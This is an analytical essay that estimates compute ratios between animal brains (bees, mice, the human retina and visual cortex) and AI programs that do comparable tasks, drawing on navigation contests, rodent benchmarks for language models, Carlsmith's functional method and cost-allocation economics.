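The bee comparison did not match training, since the bees practised in the maze and the program practised on labelled photographs. Some researchers have met a much stricter standard by matching the whole experience of newborn animals and machines. Even in the same apparatus, earlier learning can change what a subject does. Guimaraes (2025) put people in a maze adapted from a mouse experiment. Some of them slowed themselves down by following the walls, a maze-solving trick they already knew. The mice did not do this.

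Finally, the animal and the machine should both succeed on altered versions of the task. A program that sorts landscapes from flowers by their average brightness could match a bee's score until the lighting changes. If the bee's score then holds up and the program's collapses, the program was doing an easier task, and its compute is the amount it used for that easier task.

### Mice and programs in one virtual field

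A recent competition meets more of these conditions than the bee comparison does. In *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025), mice and programs search for the same grey object in a virtual field with trees, grass and moving shadows. The object appears up to 30 degrees to the left or right and is about as bright as its surroundings. A trial succeeds if the searcher touches the object within five seconds.

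The mouse stands on a floating ball with its head held still, and its running moves the view on three screens around it. The program gets a greyscale image of 86 by 155 pixels and outputs how far to move forwards or sideways and how far to turn. Competitors trained their programs, called agents, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Each agent earned 20 points for reaching the object and lost one for each action.

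The object takes up about 5.5 degrees of the view at full distance, and its position varies over 60 degrees. A mouse that ran straight ahead would therefore hit it on roughly one trial in eleven, or somewhat more often because its body has width. Mice typically took 13 sessions to learn the task, and then succeeded on over 70 per cent of trials.

Schneider and colleagues measured this baseline in the same virtual field that the agents use, with three expert mice in six sessions of about 210 trials each. To reduce the problem of motivation, they restricted the mice's water and ended sessions when the animals had drunk enough and began to slow down. A failed trial may still mean that the mouse saw the object but didn't run fast enough. They also kept only recording sessions in which a mouse reached 70 per cent, their standard for an expert, so the figure of "over 70 per cent" partly reflects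 which sessions they kept.

The inputs match only roughly. The agent's picture, at about 0.4 degrees per pixel, is 2.4 times finer than a mouse can see, but it is only about 60 degrees wide, while the screens cover 200. The mice also learned only in clear conditions, whereas the agents could practise in fog too. The agents then faced clear scenes, fog and three alterations that the organisers kept secret.

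The Mouse vs. AI competition's website describes the mice's drop in success under degraded vision as modest. Schneider and colleagues' own baseline agents often failed in such conditions, but the winning entry did not. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.4 per cent for that entry, the mean of two success rates, 96.8 and 94.0. The paper describes the first as success in standard conditions and the second as success in altered ones, while the organisers define them as the average over all conditions and the lowest in any one. Under either definition, the agent performed well in altered scenes, with a network of only two convolutional layers and about 1.4 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

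Larger networks did worse. A 24-layer network with about 8 million parameters had success rates of 81 and 51 per cent, while a four-layer version with about 3 million had 91 and 84. When the team added artificial rain, fog and darkness to the four-layer network's training pictures, its score fell from 87.7 to 59.8. Rescaling the input picture, which removes overall changes in brightness, helped most, raising the small network's score from 91.8 to 95.4. So a machine doesn't necessarily need more compute to pass altered versions of a task, at least when the task is as simple as this one.

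The agent needed more practice than a mouse. Pham and colleagues trained it for 1.75 million steps, and at each step it received a picture and took an action. At ten steps per second, that is about 49 hours of experience, compared with about four hours for a mouse.

### A compute ratio for the mouse

We can calculate the winning agent's running compute from its published layer sizes. Its two convolutional layers take 0.78 and 1.33 million multiply-accumulates. The layer that condenses their output to 256 numbers takes another 1.33 million, and the rest of the network takes 0.20 million. The total is 3.63 million, or about 7.3e6 FLOP per decision.

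According to the training guide for Mouse vs. AI, an agent decides once every five steps of the simulation. A step in Unity, the game software behind the virtual field, normally lasts 0.02 seconds. If the organisers kept that setting, the agent makes ten decisions per second and uses 7.3e7 FLOP/s.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, compared with 1e11 in Carlsmith's human estimate. Assume that a mouse neuron has as many synapses as a human one and needs as much compute. The middle of Carlsmith's ranges, 2e15 FLOP/s for a human, then becomes about 1.4e12 for a mouse. Charging the whole brain to the task gives

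$$R = \frac{1.4 \times 10^{12}}{7.3 \times 10^{6} \times 10} \approx 19{,}000$$

Carlsmith's full ranges would put the figure anywhere from about 190 to 1.9 million. The central figure of 19,000 would fall to about 4,300 if the agent had to make a new decision for every frame on the mouse's screens, 45 times per second. If instead only a tenth of the brain counts as working on the task, 19,000 would fall to 1,900.

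The agent also outperforms the mice, so a smaller network might match them, which would raise the ratio. On the other hand, the mouse has to keep its balance on a ball and coordinate four legs, while the three numbers directly control the movement of the agent's body.

The ratio of 19,000 mostly reflects the size of the brain being compared. If a person played the same game and we compared their brain with the same network, the ratio would be about 27 million, even though the person would probably be no better than the agent at finding the grey object. As with adding two numbers, we would learn nothing new about the machine from the higher ratio.

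### Similar scores, different behaviour

Mice and agents can also reach similar scores while behaving very differently, as *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) found. Eight mice crossed a six-sided arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot predator hunted them and puffed air at them if it caught them. The agents did the same task in a simulation. The mice reached the goal uncaught in 86 per cent of runs, and the main agent in about 80 per cent. The mouse baseline is measured here too.

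| | Mice | Main agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal uncaught | 86% | about 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Runs that mostly followed the walls | about 70% | 0% |
| Runs with a wait near the start | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average length of a run, in quarter-second steps | 14.0 | 7.1 |

The places that the mice and the agent visited overlapped by only 20.9 per cent. The mice paused at the entrance and behind obstacles when they couldn't see the robot, and they kept to the walls. The agent went straight to the water.

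The mice and the agent may have behaved differently partly because they had different goals. Han and colleagues gave the agent one point for reaching the goal and took away one for a puff of air, since water and air are both mild stimuli, but a mouse may fear the robot much more than this scoring implies. The behaviour of the modified agents fits this explanation. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by 200 as the agent replayed its past experience, it took more varied routes and followed walls more. When they also penalised situations in which the agent's possible actions had very different expected results, it began to pause, doing so in 32.4 per cent of runs. It took about 14 steps, and its overlap with the mice rose to 86.1 per cent.

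Equal scores are enough to support a claim about how much compute it takes to get past this robot, but not a claim that a machine could take over from the mouse, because the mouse's caution may help it a great deal against a predator that is faster or that kills. An experimenter could test this by changing the robot's speed or search pattern and seeing how the mouse and the machine cope without further training.

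The difference in behaviour has only a modest effect on the compute ratio, though. Both modifications change how the agent learns, without adding to the compute it uses for each decision afterwards. The cautious agent takes twice as many steps, so it uses about twice as much compute in a run. Requiring mouse-like behaviour as well as a similar score would therefore cut the ratio by about half.

The inputs are a much bigger obstacle. Han and colleagues gave their agents ten numbers, including the agent's own position, the distance to the goal and, when the robot is in view, the robot's position. A mouse has to work out this information from what it sees. The main agent's compute also depends on the size of its network and on how many possible futures it simulates before each move, and the paper lists neither. The team also trained some simpler agents with two layers of 256 units, which need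 about 1.4e5 FLOP per decision and decide four times per second, or about 5.6e5 FLOP/s. The mouse brain's 1.4e12 FLOP/s is 2.5 million times that rate. This ratio doesn't measure the agents' efficiency, because they didn't have to process visual input.

The researchers also gave ChatGPT-4, a language model, a picture of the arena and a written description of the task, and let it steer the simulated mouse. The model wrote that it was moving cautiously but then went straight in, much like the trained agents.

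### Rodent tests for language models

Unlike the foraging network, language models, which are programs that read and write text, can do many different tasks. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) gave thirteen of them nine standard laboratory tests for rodents. In the water maze, for instance, a mouse swims until it finds a hidden platform, and in the shuttle box a rat learns to change compartments when a signal warns of a shock. The models received each test as a map or view drawn in text characters, and they could move forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. The instructions did not include the goal of any particular test, so a model had to discover it from the rewards.

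The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 86.7 per cent of trials on average, compared with 78.9 per cent for rodents. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model with published parameters, reached 68.0 per cent, and random moves reached 38.0 per cent.

No rodents took these versions of the tests, so Bugaud estimated the rodent figure from published learning curves, converting measures such as the length of a swim into a rough share of successful trials. Bugaud warns that the values are only order-of-magnitude reference points. Some depend heavily on the choice of source. The 70 per cent for the shuttle box comes from rats that had been exercising, while rats that had not been exercising scored about 53 per cent. The 80 per cent for one memory test is the pass mark the experimenters set for their rats.

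The models' average is also inflated, because Bugaud drew each test in three ways and kept each model's best result. Most of the leading models had ten trials per drawing. With ten trials, a model whose true success rate was 80 per cent on all three drawings would average about 90 per cent by luck alone. Using only the map seen from above lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 per cent. That range is too close to 78.9 per cent to say which side did better.

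In some tests, the model's task was different from the animal's. A mouse in the water maze can't see the platform, but the model's text map marks it with a symbol, and a simple route-finding program reaches it every time. Results also varied widely between tests, which averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.7 solved every trial of an eight-arm maze with four baited arms, compared with an estimated 70 per cent for rodents. In the shuttle box, most of the leading models scored only 10 to 40 per cent.

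A single score for a language model understates its ability, much as 60 per cent may understate a bee's. In Bugaud's side experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored anywhere from 20 to 57 per cent, depending on factors such as how many moves it had to choose at once and how many past observations it could see. Smaller models sometimes lost a turn because they wrote an answer that the software couldn't read.

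CheeseBench cannot give a proper compute ratio, because the rodent scores are estimates and the leading models' sizes are not public. But a rough calculation is possible for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. A language model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it reads or writes, so this model uses about 1.4e10 FLOP per token. At that rate, 100 tokens take as much compute as the whole mouse brain is estimated to use in one second.

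If the instructions, recent maps and reply total 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, and the model chooses eight moves at a time, those eight moves take 1.4e13 FLOP. Han and colleagues cite evidence that rodents make two to five decisions per second as they find their way, so a mouse would need 1.6 to 4 seconds to make eight. Its whole brain would use 2e12 to 6e12 FLOP in that time. That is 0.16 to 0.4 times the compute of this general-purpose model, which can also write essays, whereas the mouse brain uses 19,000 times more compute than a specialist model. The general-purpose model still falls short of the rodents' estimated score.

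## Comparing one part of a brain with a program that does its job

Because animals have abilities that a program lacks, the usual comparison includes only the part of the brain that does the program's job. A program that only sorts pictures can be compared with the region that handles pictures, leaving out the regions for flight or balance. Forecasters also use programs to estimate the compute of a whole brain. They take the FLOP/s of a program that does a region's job as an estimate for that region, then scale up based on the region's size. Carlsmith calls this the functional method.

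The functional method starts from a program that already does the job, so nobody has to guess how much of a cell's activity matters. This is an advantage over the mechanistic method, which adds up synapses and neurons. In his report for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith imagines someone counting the parts of a V100 chip without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2e10 transistors and runs at 1e9 clock cycles per second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can actually perform. A count of synapses could overestimate the brain's compute in the same way.

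### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons. A million of them, the ganglion cells, send signals down the optic nerve, and each signals whether there is an edge or some movement in its own small patch of the image. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina seems to process about ten images per second, so a program that matched it would need

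$$100 \times 10^6 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. That gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 1e14 instructions per second. An instruction isn't quite the same thing as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

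Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed instead that efficient programs would reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons achieves together.

The scaling step is much less certain than the multiplication before it, because the same billion instructions for the retina can become anything from 1e12 to 1e15 for the brain, depending on the scaling method. Sarpeshkar, whose synapse model Carlsmith also uses, gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, for a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. The brain is then only about 4,000 times larger, and the total falls to 4e12. Scaling by neurons gives 1e12, because the brain has only about a thousand times as many as the retina. Scaling by synapses gives up to 1e15. Moravec preferred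 volume because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has written on brain emulation, preferred neurons because the two tissues differ too much in structure.

### Networks fitted to the retina

Neuroscientists have since trained artificial networks to predict how individual ganglion cells fire in response to natural scenes, and these networks need far more compute. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) fitted a three-layer network to salamander cells. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020) reports how much compute it needs. Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford, helped create the network.

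The network receives the last 40 frames of a film, each 50 by 50 pixels and lasting 10 milliseconds. Its first layer applies filters 15 pixels square to all 40 frames, which takes 1.87e8 FLOP. The second layer takes 1.05e7 FLOP and the last about 11,000. The total is 1.97e8 FLOP every 10 milliseconds, or about 2e10 FLOP/s, and the first layer uses 95 per cent of it.

That is the compute for predicting one ganglion cell. Predicting more cells enlarges only the last layer, so the compute per cell falls as more cells share the rest of the network.

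| Cells sharing one network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a million cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2e10 | 2e16 |
| 10, as in a typical experiment | 2e9 | 2e15 |
| 676 | 3e7 | 3e13 |
| 2,500 | 9e6 | 9e12 |

Carlsmith uses the last row, rounded to 1e13, though he says he doesn't know how many cells to assume. For a second network, which Batty and colleagues (2017) fitted to primate cells, he estimates 1e8 FLOP/s per cell and 1e14 for the retina. Scaling the retina estimates up to the whole brain gives 1e16 to 1e19 FLOP/s for the first network and 1e17 to 1e20 for the second. Most of this combined range is above the mechanistic method's estimate of 1e13 to 1e17.

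The fitted networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times more compute than Moravec allowed for the same tissue. His list of the retina's functions left out several, including anticipating where a moving object will be, responding when an expected flash fails to arrive, and adapting to changes in light. But Carlsmith would be surprised if these functions added that much compute.

The more likely reason is that the networks have a different job. Moravec's program has to find edges and movement, whereas a fitted network has to reproduce the firing of particular cells, moment by moment. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to save compute, uses about 1e10 FLOP/s when it labels ten pictures per second. That is half as much as the retinal network uses, even though EfficientNet-B2 takes in larger pictures, in colour, and must find edges and much else to name the object.

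For comparing abilities, whether a network finds what the animal needs to see is a better standard than how closely it predicts a cell's firing. A network can do well on the second and still fail on the first. Baccus gives the example of a model that misses a tiger in the bushes, an error that would barely change its statistical fit. He also expects that a fairly small network would be enough for the retina, and that adding some of the retina's own non-linear mechanisms could make his networks simpler. But when he spoke to Open Philanthropy, his group had not tested whether the network captured correlations between cells, and had done little with dim light. I would still treat the figures of 1e16 and above as what a first attempt at prediction happened to use, and as weak evidence of what the retina's job requires.

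### An image classifier and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also applied the functional method to the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that does most visual processing, by comparing it with the program EfficientNet-B2. The program's top five guesses include the right label for about 95 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, which is about as good as one human annotator managed. It needs 1e9 FLOP per photograph, or 1e10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise.

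The visual cortex does a great deal besides naming objects, so Carlsmith charges only part of it to classification. He also allows for the program being worse than a person. Written as a formula, his estimate is

$$B = \frac{F \times k}{v \times c}$$

where $B$ is the whole brain's compute, $F$ is the program's 1e10 FLOP/s, and $k$ is the factor by which the program would have to grow to become fully human-level. $v$ is the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons, and $c$ is the fraction of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to classification while a person is doing it.

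For $v$, he found no good count of the neurons in the whole visual cortex and uses 1e9 to 1e10, or 1 to 10 per cent of the brain. For $c$, his high value is 10 per cent and his middle value is 1 per cent. His low value of 0.3 per cent comes from counting 1 per cent of V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. He takes V1 to hold about a third of the visual cortex's neurons.

The allowance $k$ also has three values, 10, 100 and 1,000. A factor of ten roughly covers the difference in input, since the program receives about 150,000 numbers per picture while a million fibres lead from each eye. A factor of 100 is the extra compute used by BiT-L, a larger classifier that copes better with the ObjectNet photographs. Earlier classifiers' scores had fallen by 40 to 45 per cent on that set. The third value adds another factor of ten for remaining weaknesses, and Carlsmith says he more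 or less invented it.

| Case | Share of visual cortex ($c$) | Allowance ($k$) | Whole brain, FLOP/s | Compute ratio if the brain is 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 | 10 to 100 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 | 0.1 to 1 |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 | 0.003 to 0.03 |

I added the last column, which gives the ratio of the brain's share of compute to the compute of a program scaled up by the factor $k$. Carlsmith's calculation cannot produce this ratio by itself, because it assumes that a fully human-level program would use exactly as much compute as the brain's share, which makes the ratio 1. The column instead takes $B$ from his best guess using the mechanistic method. In the low case, the scaled-up program needs up to 100 times less compute than the brain's share, and in the high case it needs hundreds of times more.

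Carlsmith takes these results as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low, since the estimates rise well above 1e17 only when they combine a tiny share with a large allowance.

### The same shares for the bee

The honeybee ratio of 150 is based on all of the bee's mushroom bodies. Applying Carlsmith's shares lowers it considerably. In the table below, the middle column covers only the mushroom bodies, and the last column adds the optic lobes, which brings the total to about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons.

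| Share of the region charged | Mushroom bodies only | With the optic lobes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 370 |
| 10% | 15 | 37 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.3% | 0.5 | 1.1 |

These ratios are for the four-layer network that matches the bees' score. They are not adjusted for the program's weaknesses, and applying Carlsmith's smallest adjustment would divide them all by ten.

In a bee, a share of 0.3 per cent would be about 1,100 of the 368,000 neurons in the mushroom bodies. The magazine Yale Scientific describes a computer model of bee vision in which about 36 neurons, modelled on those of the lobula, a part of the optic lobe, were enough to recognise patterns accurately. By that standard 1,100 neurons seems generous, but a real lobula works on signals that earlier layers of the optic lobe have already processed, and a fair count has to include those layers. Counting only the 36 neurons is like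 counting only the last layer of a program. It's also unclear whether a share guessed for human cortex should apply to an insect with a hundred thousand times fewer neurons.

### V1 and CoAtNet-7

A LessWrong post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, makes a simpler version of the cortex estimate. It pairs the whole of V1 with CoAtNet-7, a much larger classifier with 2.5 billion parameters. V1 has 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and CoAtNet-7 uses 2.6e12 FLOP per picture. At ten pictures per second,

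$$B = \frac{86 \times 10^9}{280 \times 10^6} \times 2.6 \times 10^{12} \times 10 \approx 8 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

This is close to the upper end of Carlsmith's middle case, but the agreement is weak evidence because the estimate depends heavily on the choice of classifier. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times more compute than EfficientNet-B2. If the post had used the smaller program and still matched it to all of V1, the answer would have been 3e12. The post used CoAtNet-7 because it was one of the best classifiers available, but the best classifier is rarely the one that does the job with the least compute.

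The post's author withdraws its main assumption, having realised after collecting most of the data that the visual cortex does much more than label still pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. It also assembles a scene from the blurred fragments that the eyes pick up as they move, follows motion, and perhaps builds something like a three-dimensional model, although later visual areas may do some of this. The author adds that the eye has 120 million rods, while the picture has only a quarter of a million pixels. This comparison overstates the difference in input, because the retina condenses the rods' output to about a million signals per eye before it reaches V1, and a colour picture of that size contains nearly 800,000 numbers.

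### Whether the region has one job

All these estimates assume that we know what the region is for. Several neuroscientists told Carlsmith that the old view of specialised regions is misleading. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to images also carry signals about how the animal is moving. When a mouse runs along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places, its V1 responds differently to each depending on where the mouse thinks it is.

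Recordings allow a rough estimate of how much of V1's activity a classifier accounts for. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in the V1 of monkeys looking at pictures. In about half of them, the picture explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing, and the average among those was 28 per cent. A network trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that. Multiplying the three figures gives

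$$0.5 \times 0.28 \times 0.5 = 0.07$$

or 7 per cent, which is within Carlsmith's range for $c$. But we can't simply read this as the share of V1 that classifies pictures. Some of the unexplained firing is probably noise, which no program would have to reproduce. And some of the firing that the network does predict may serve other purposes, such as guiding a hand, because edges are useful for many things.

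Carlsmith himself worries that the share may have no true value. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. One could answer very cautiously, "at least a millionth", but it isn't clear that the caution helps, because a wheelbarrow moves a load by a different means rather than doing part of what legs do.

### Whether the program does all of it

An image classifier does only a small part of what human vision does, and it has been hard to say whether it matches a person even at that part. People can probably distinguish more than 10,000 categories, some as specific as one particular mug, while ImageNet has 1,000. When Geirhos and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures for a fifth of a second, networks were more accurate than people by over 5 percentage points on ordinary pictures, but people generally did better on altered ones.

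Choosing a broader visual task changes the estimate a great deal. EfficientDet-D7, a program that finds every object in a picture and marks where it is, uses 3e11 FLOP per picture, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith notes that starting from this program could add a few powers of ten to his estimates. But the share of the visual cortex assumed to do the same job would also have to rise, since the program does more of what the cortex does. Nobody has measured these shares, but if detecting objects occupies 10 per cent of the visual cortex and classifying them 1 per cent, the estimate for the brain rises 30-fold instead of 300-fold.

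### Whether other regions cost the same per neuron

Scaling up from one region to a whole brain assumes that compute per neuron is about the same everywhere. The cerebellum is the clearest problem for this assumption. It has about 69 billion neurons, 80 per cent of the brain's total, but only a tenth of the brain's mass, and it uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy. Most of its neurons are tiny and have only a few synapses each. If we ignore the cerebellum and scale up from V1 to the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, the CoAtNet-7 figure falls from 8e15 to 1.5e15.

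Signals in the retina mostly run one way, while regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to each other. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that this feedback could make the exact timing of spikes matter more, in which case a model that averages over 10 milliseconds would be too coarse. He answered "maybe" when asked whether a cortical neuron needs about as much compute as a retinal one.

Different starting points lead to quite different totals, so compute per neuron varies, or the programs don't all do their regions' jobs equally well, or both. The last three rows of this table come from estimates by Eric Drexler and Ray Kurzweil that Carlsmith lists but did not check.

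| Starting point | Program | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | Edge and motion detection | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Retina | Networks fitted to recordings | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Visual cortex | EfficientNet-B2 | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| V1 | CoAtNet-7 | 8e15 |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 | 1e12 |
| Translation | Google's translation network | 1e13 |
| Locating sounds | Simulation of the auditory system | 1e14 |

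### Whether networks have already caught up with whole regions

Jacob Cannell, who has long argued that brains and artificial networks learn in similar ways, thinks that the best networks had matched some brain regions by 2022. His evidence for vision is CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, which could classify many kinds of picture without specific training for them. He ranks it between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a human. He estimates that classification uses about 10 per cent of the neurons involved in vision, and that progress on other visual tasks tends to follow progress on classification.

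For language, he cites brain-imaging studies in which language models and the brain's language areas represented words in similar ways, at matching stages of processing. On some tests, the models predicted all the brain activity that was predictable from the words. This supports the idea that the models and these areas do a similar job, but it doesn't show that the models do everything the areas do, because the scores exclude activity that the words don't drive.

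Cannell also finds that the matched pairs used similar amounts of compute. He counts all the compute used for learning, which for a brain means its activity until maturity. On that measure, the monkey's visual cortex and CLIP each used about 1e21 operations. The human language areas used 1e24, and Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, used 6e23. But this similarity depends on how he converts spikes to operations. He counts about 100 operations for each spike that arrives at a synapse, arguing that current networks would need that many to do the same work. If he counted one operation per spike, the monkey's cortex would have used 100 times less compute than CLIP, and the language areas 60 times less than Chinchilla.

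Cannell had first compared whole animals, and placed a program that plays the video game Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven. A reader objected that a patient trainer can teach a cat to respond to commands, which the program could not learn to do. Cannell still thought the program was at least as capable in the ways that matter for general AI, but he expanded the part of his argument about brain regions, where the program and the region do more similar tasks.

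Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, is more cautious about neuron counts. He thinks we can't directly compare the number of neurons in a brain, or even just its cortex, with the size of a program until programs do everything the animal does. He still compares some brain regions with programs, counting each synapse as one parameter, and the results show why caution is needed.

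| Region | Estimated synapses | Program, with its parameters | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language areas | 400 to 700 billion | PaLM, a language model: 540 billion | about 1 |
| Visual cortex | 3 to 5 trillion | DALL-E 2, an image generator: 12 billion | 250 to 420 |
| Auditory cortex | 700 billion to 1 trillion | Whisper, a speech transcriber: 1.2 billion | 580 to 830 |

Millidge suggests that the figures may be high because brains are inefficient at sight and hearing, or because they are solving a much harder problem than the programs are, such as making sense of continuous moving scenes. We can't tell which from the size of the region. Parameters are also a poor guide to compute in image programs, which use the same parameter at many positions in a picture.

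Converting to FLOP is easier for language. The middle of Carlsmith's ranges gives about 7e12 FLOP/s for language areas with 550 million neurons and 550 billion synapses. PaLM needs about 1.1e12 FLOP per token, so at a reading speed of 250 words per minute, or five to six tokens per second, it uses about 6e12 FLOP/s. The compute ratio of brain to model is therefore about 1.2, assuming PaLM is the smallest model that can do the job. If a model with 7 billion parameters can do it, the ratio is about 90.

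The language areas also control the movements of speech, which PaLM does not need to do. But PaLM also answers questions about history and writes computer code, and a person would use memory and reasoning in other parts of the brain for those tasks. Counting only the language areas therefore understates the compute the brain would use for the same work. Leaving out brain regions can thus bias a comparison against a broad program, whereas comparing a classifier with a bee's whole brain favours the classifier.

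## How to charge a broad system for one task

Leaving out brain regions excludes only some of the compute an animal uses for other tasks, because the remaining regions also do many jobs. The mushroom bodies, whose compute Shor counted toward picture-sorting, also handle smells and tastes. How much of their compute to count toward one task depends on the purpose of the comparison.

### Shah's objection

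Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Shor's study. Engineers trained the program only for few-shot classification, whereas evolution shaped the bee for many tasks, of which sorting pictures is at most one. From this alone, we should expect the program to need less compute for the task, because a specialist can leave out whatever the task doesn't require. A ratio in the program's favour therefore partly reflects how narrow the program is. Only the advantage that remains after correcting for this can show that machines use compute more efficiently than brains.

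Shah gave examples of how a bee's vision might be broader than the program's. A bee uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance, whereas the program's features only have to separate categories. A bee might also correctly classify stylised pictures that the program could not, though the evidence on this is thin. Another reader recalled that bees were narrow and poor with abstract shapes, and Shor replied that they did well in the symmetry experiment.

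Anyone with a broad system that does a task can strip out the parts the task doesn't need, so the most efficient narrow system needs no more compute than the most efficient broad one. It may need just as much, if the task needs every part. And a particular narrow program may be far from the most efficient. ResNet-12 is as narrow as the four-layer network but uses 37 times the compute.

It's also easy to confuse breadth with being badly suited to a task. People would still be bad at arithmetic if they had no other abilities, and bees may be badly suited to sorting photographs in the same way. This poor fit could also raise the ratio, and correcting for breadth would not remove its effect.

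Another comment on Shor's post argued that bees would probably have evolved far fewer neurons if they had to do only this one task to survive. Such a bee would be the right comparison for the program, since both would be equally narrow, but its neurons can't be counted because it is hypothetical.

### Five amounts for the same task

"The compute a brain uses for a task" can mean several things, as an invented example shows. Suppose a brain recognises flowers, avoids obstacles and finds the way home. A shared visual stage uses 80 units of compute and feeds three further stages, one for each task, which use 5 units each, so the whole brain uses 95. A brain built only to recognise flowers would need 20 units, 15 for a simpler visual stage and 5 for the recognition stage. A program that recognises flowers equally well uses 10.

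| What someone wants to know | What to charge | Units | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute comes with an animal that can do the task | The whole brain | 95 | 9.5 |
| How much compute runs while the animal does the task | The active parts | 85 | 8.5 |
| What an average task costs when the tasks split the total | An equal share | about 32 | 3.2 |
| How efficient a brain would be if it were as narrow as the program | A brain built only for the task | 20 | 2 |
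| What it costs to add the task to a brain that already does the others | The added stage | 5 | 0.5 |

So the program uses either nearly ten times less compute than the brain or twice as much, even if all the measurements are correct. Shah's objection is about efficiency, so the relevant ratio is 2. Shor's figure of a third of the bee's brain is closer to a guess at the size of the active parts, as are Carlsmith's percentages for the visual cortex.

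Another option is to make the machine broader instead of counting less of the brain's compute. One reader suggested joining many programs into a virtual bee and seeing how much of a bee's behaviour it could reproduce. In the example, three programs of 10 units each would use 30 units, and the whole brain's 95 would be 3.2 times as much. Assigning each task an equal share of the brain's compute gives the same ratio, but only because all three programs use the same amount of compute.

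Nobody can measure a brain that doesn't exist, but the other amounts limit how much compute it could need. A brain built only for flowers would need at most the compute of the active parts, since those parts already do the job. It would need at least as much as the added stage, provided that the real brain added the task with the least extra compute, because a small separate brain for flowers would have been one way to add it. The ratio that answers Shah must therefore be between 0.5 and 8.5. This range is wide, but experimenters can at least try to measure both ends of it in a real animal.

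### How accountants divide a shared cost

Railways have the same problem, because passengers on different fares share a train and most of the cost of running it. Dodgson, Holder and colleagues (2001), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cost Allocation*, reviewed the economics for Britain's rail regulator. If a firm makes products A and B, the incremental cost of A is

$$IC(A) = C(A + B) - C(B)$$

where $C(A + B)$ is the cost of making both and $C(B)$ is the cost of making only B. The stand-alone cost of A is $C(A)$. In the brain example, these are the added stage and the brain built only for the task.

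Customers who pay less than the incremental cost of what they use are subsidized by the others, while those who pay more than the stand-alone cost would do better to set up on their own. Any charge between the two is free of subsidy, and Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the right charge within that range depends on why the cost is being divided. They also report that economists have been scathing about dividing the whole cost by a fixed rule, because such rules are essentially arbitrary and can give very different results.

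Both limits apply to groups of customers as well as to single ones, which makes them easy to get wrong. Thirty years after his own article on the subject, Faulhaber wrote in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005) that people have often misunderstood and misapplied the tests. In the brain example, the three tasks add only 15 units. The other 80 units don't belong to any single task, so adding up these increments badly understates what the brain uses.

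An equal share fails these tests in the example. It charges about 32 units for recognising flowers, which a purpose-built brain could do for 20. If the other two tasks would also need 20 units each on their own, three separate brains would use 60 units, so any division of the shared brain's 95 units must charge at least one task more than 20. Such a brain either wastes compute or also does tasks that nobody has listed. With $n$ such tasks, the shared brain uses $80 + 5n$ units and the separate brains use $20n$, so sharing saves compute from the sixth task onwards. An equal share of the six-task brain is about 18 units, which passes. The result therefore depends on having a complete list of tasks, which nobody has for a bee.

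Equal shares also ignore which tasks use the shared stage. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* gives the example of people who share an office energy bill. Splitting it equally is simple, but unfair to someone who used no energy. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, charges each member of a group the amount that member adds to the total when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

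Suppose the animal finds its way home by smell and doesn't need the visual stage for it. Homing then adds 5 units wherever it comes in the order. Recognising flowers adds 85 units if it comes before obstacle avoidance and 5 if it comes after, for an average of 45. Obstacle avoidance also averages 45. The three charges still add up to 95, but the charge for homing no longer includes a share of the visual stage.

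### Separate modules and shared circuits

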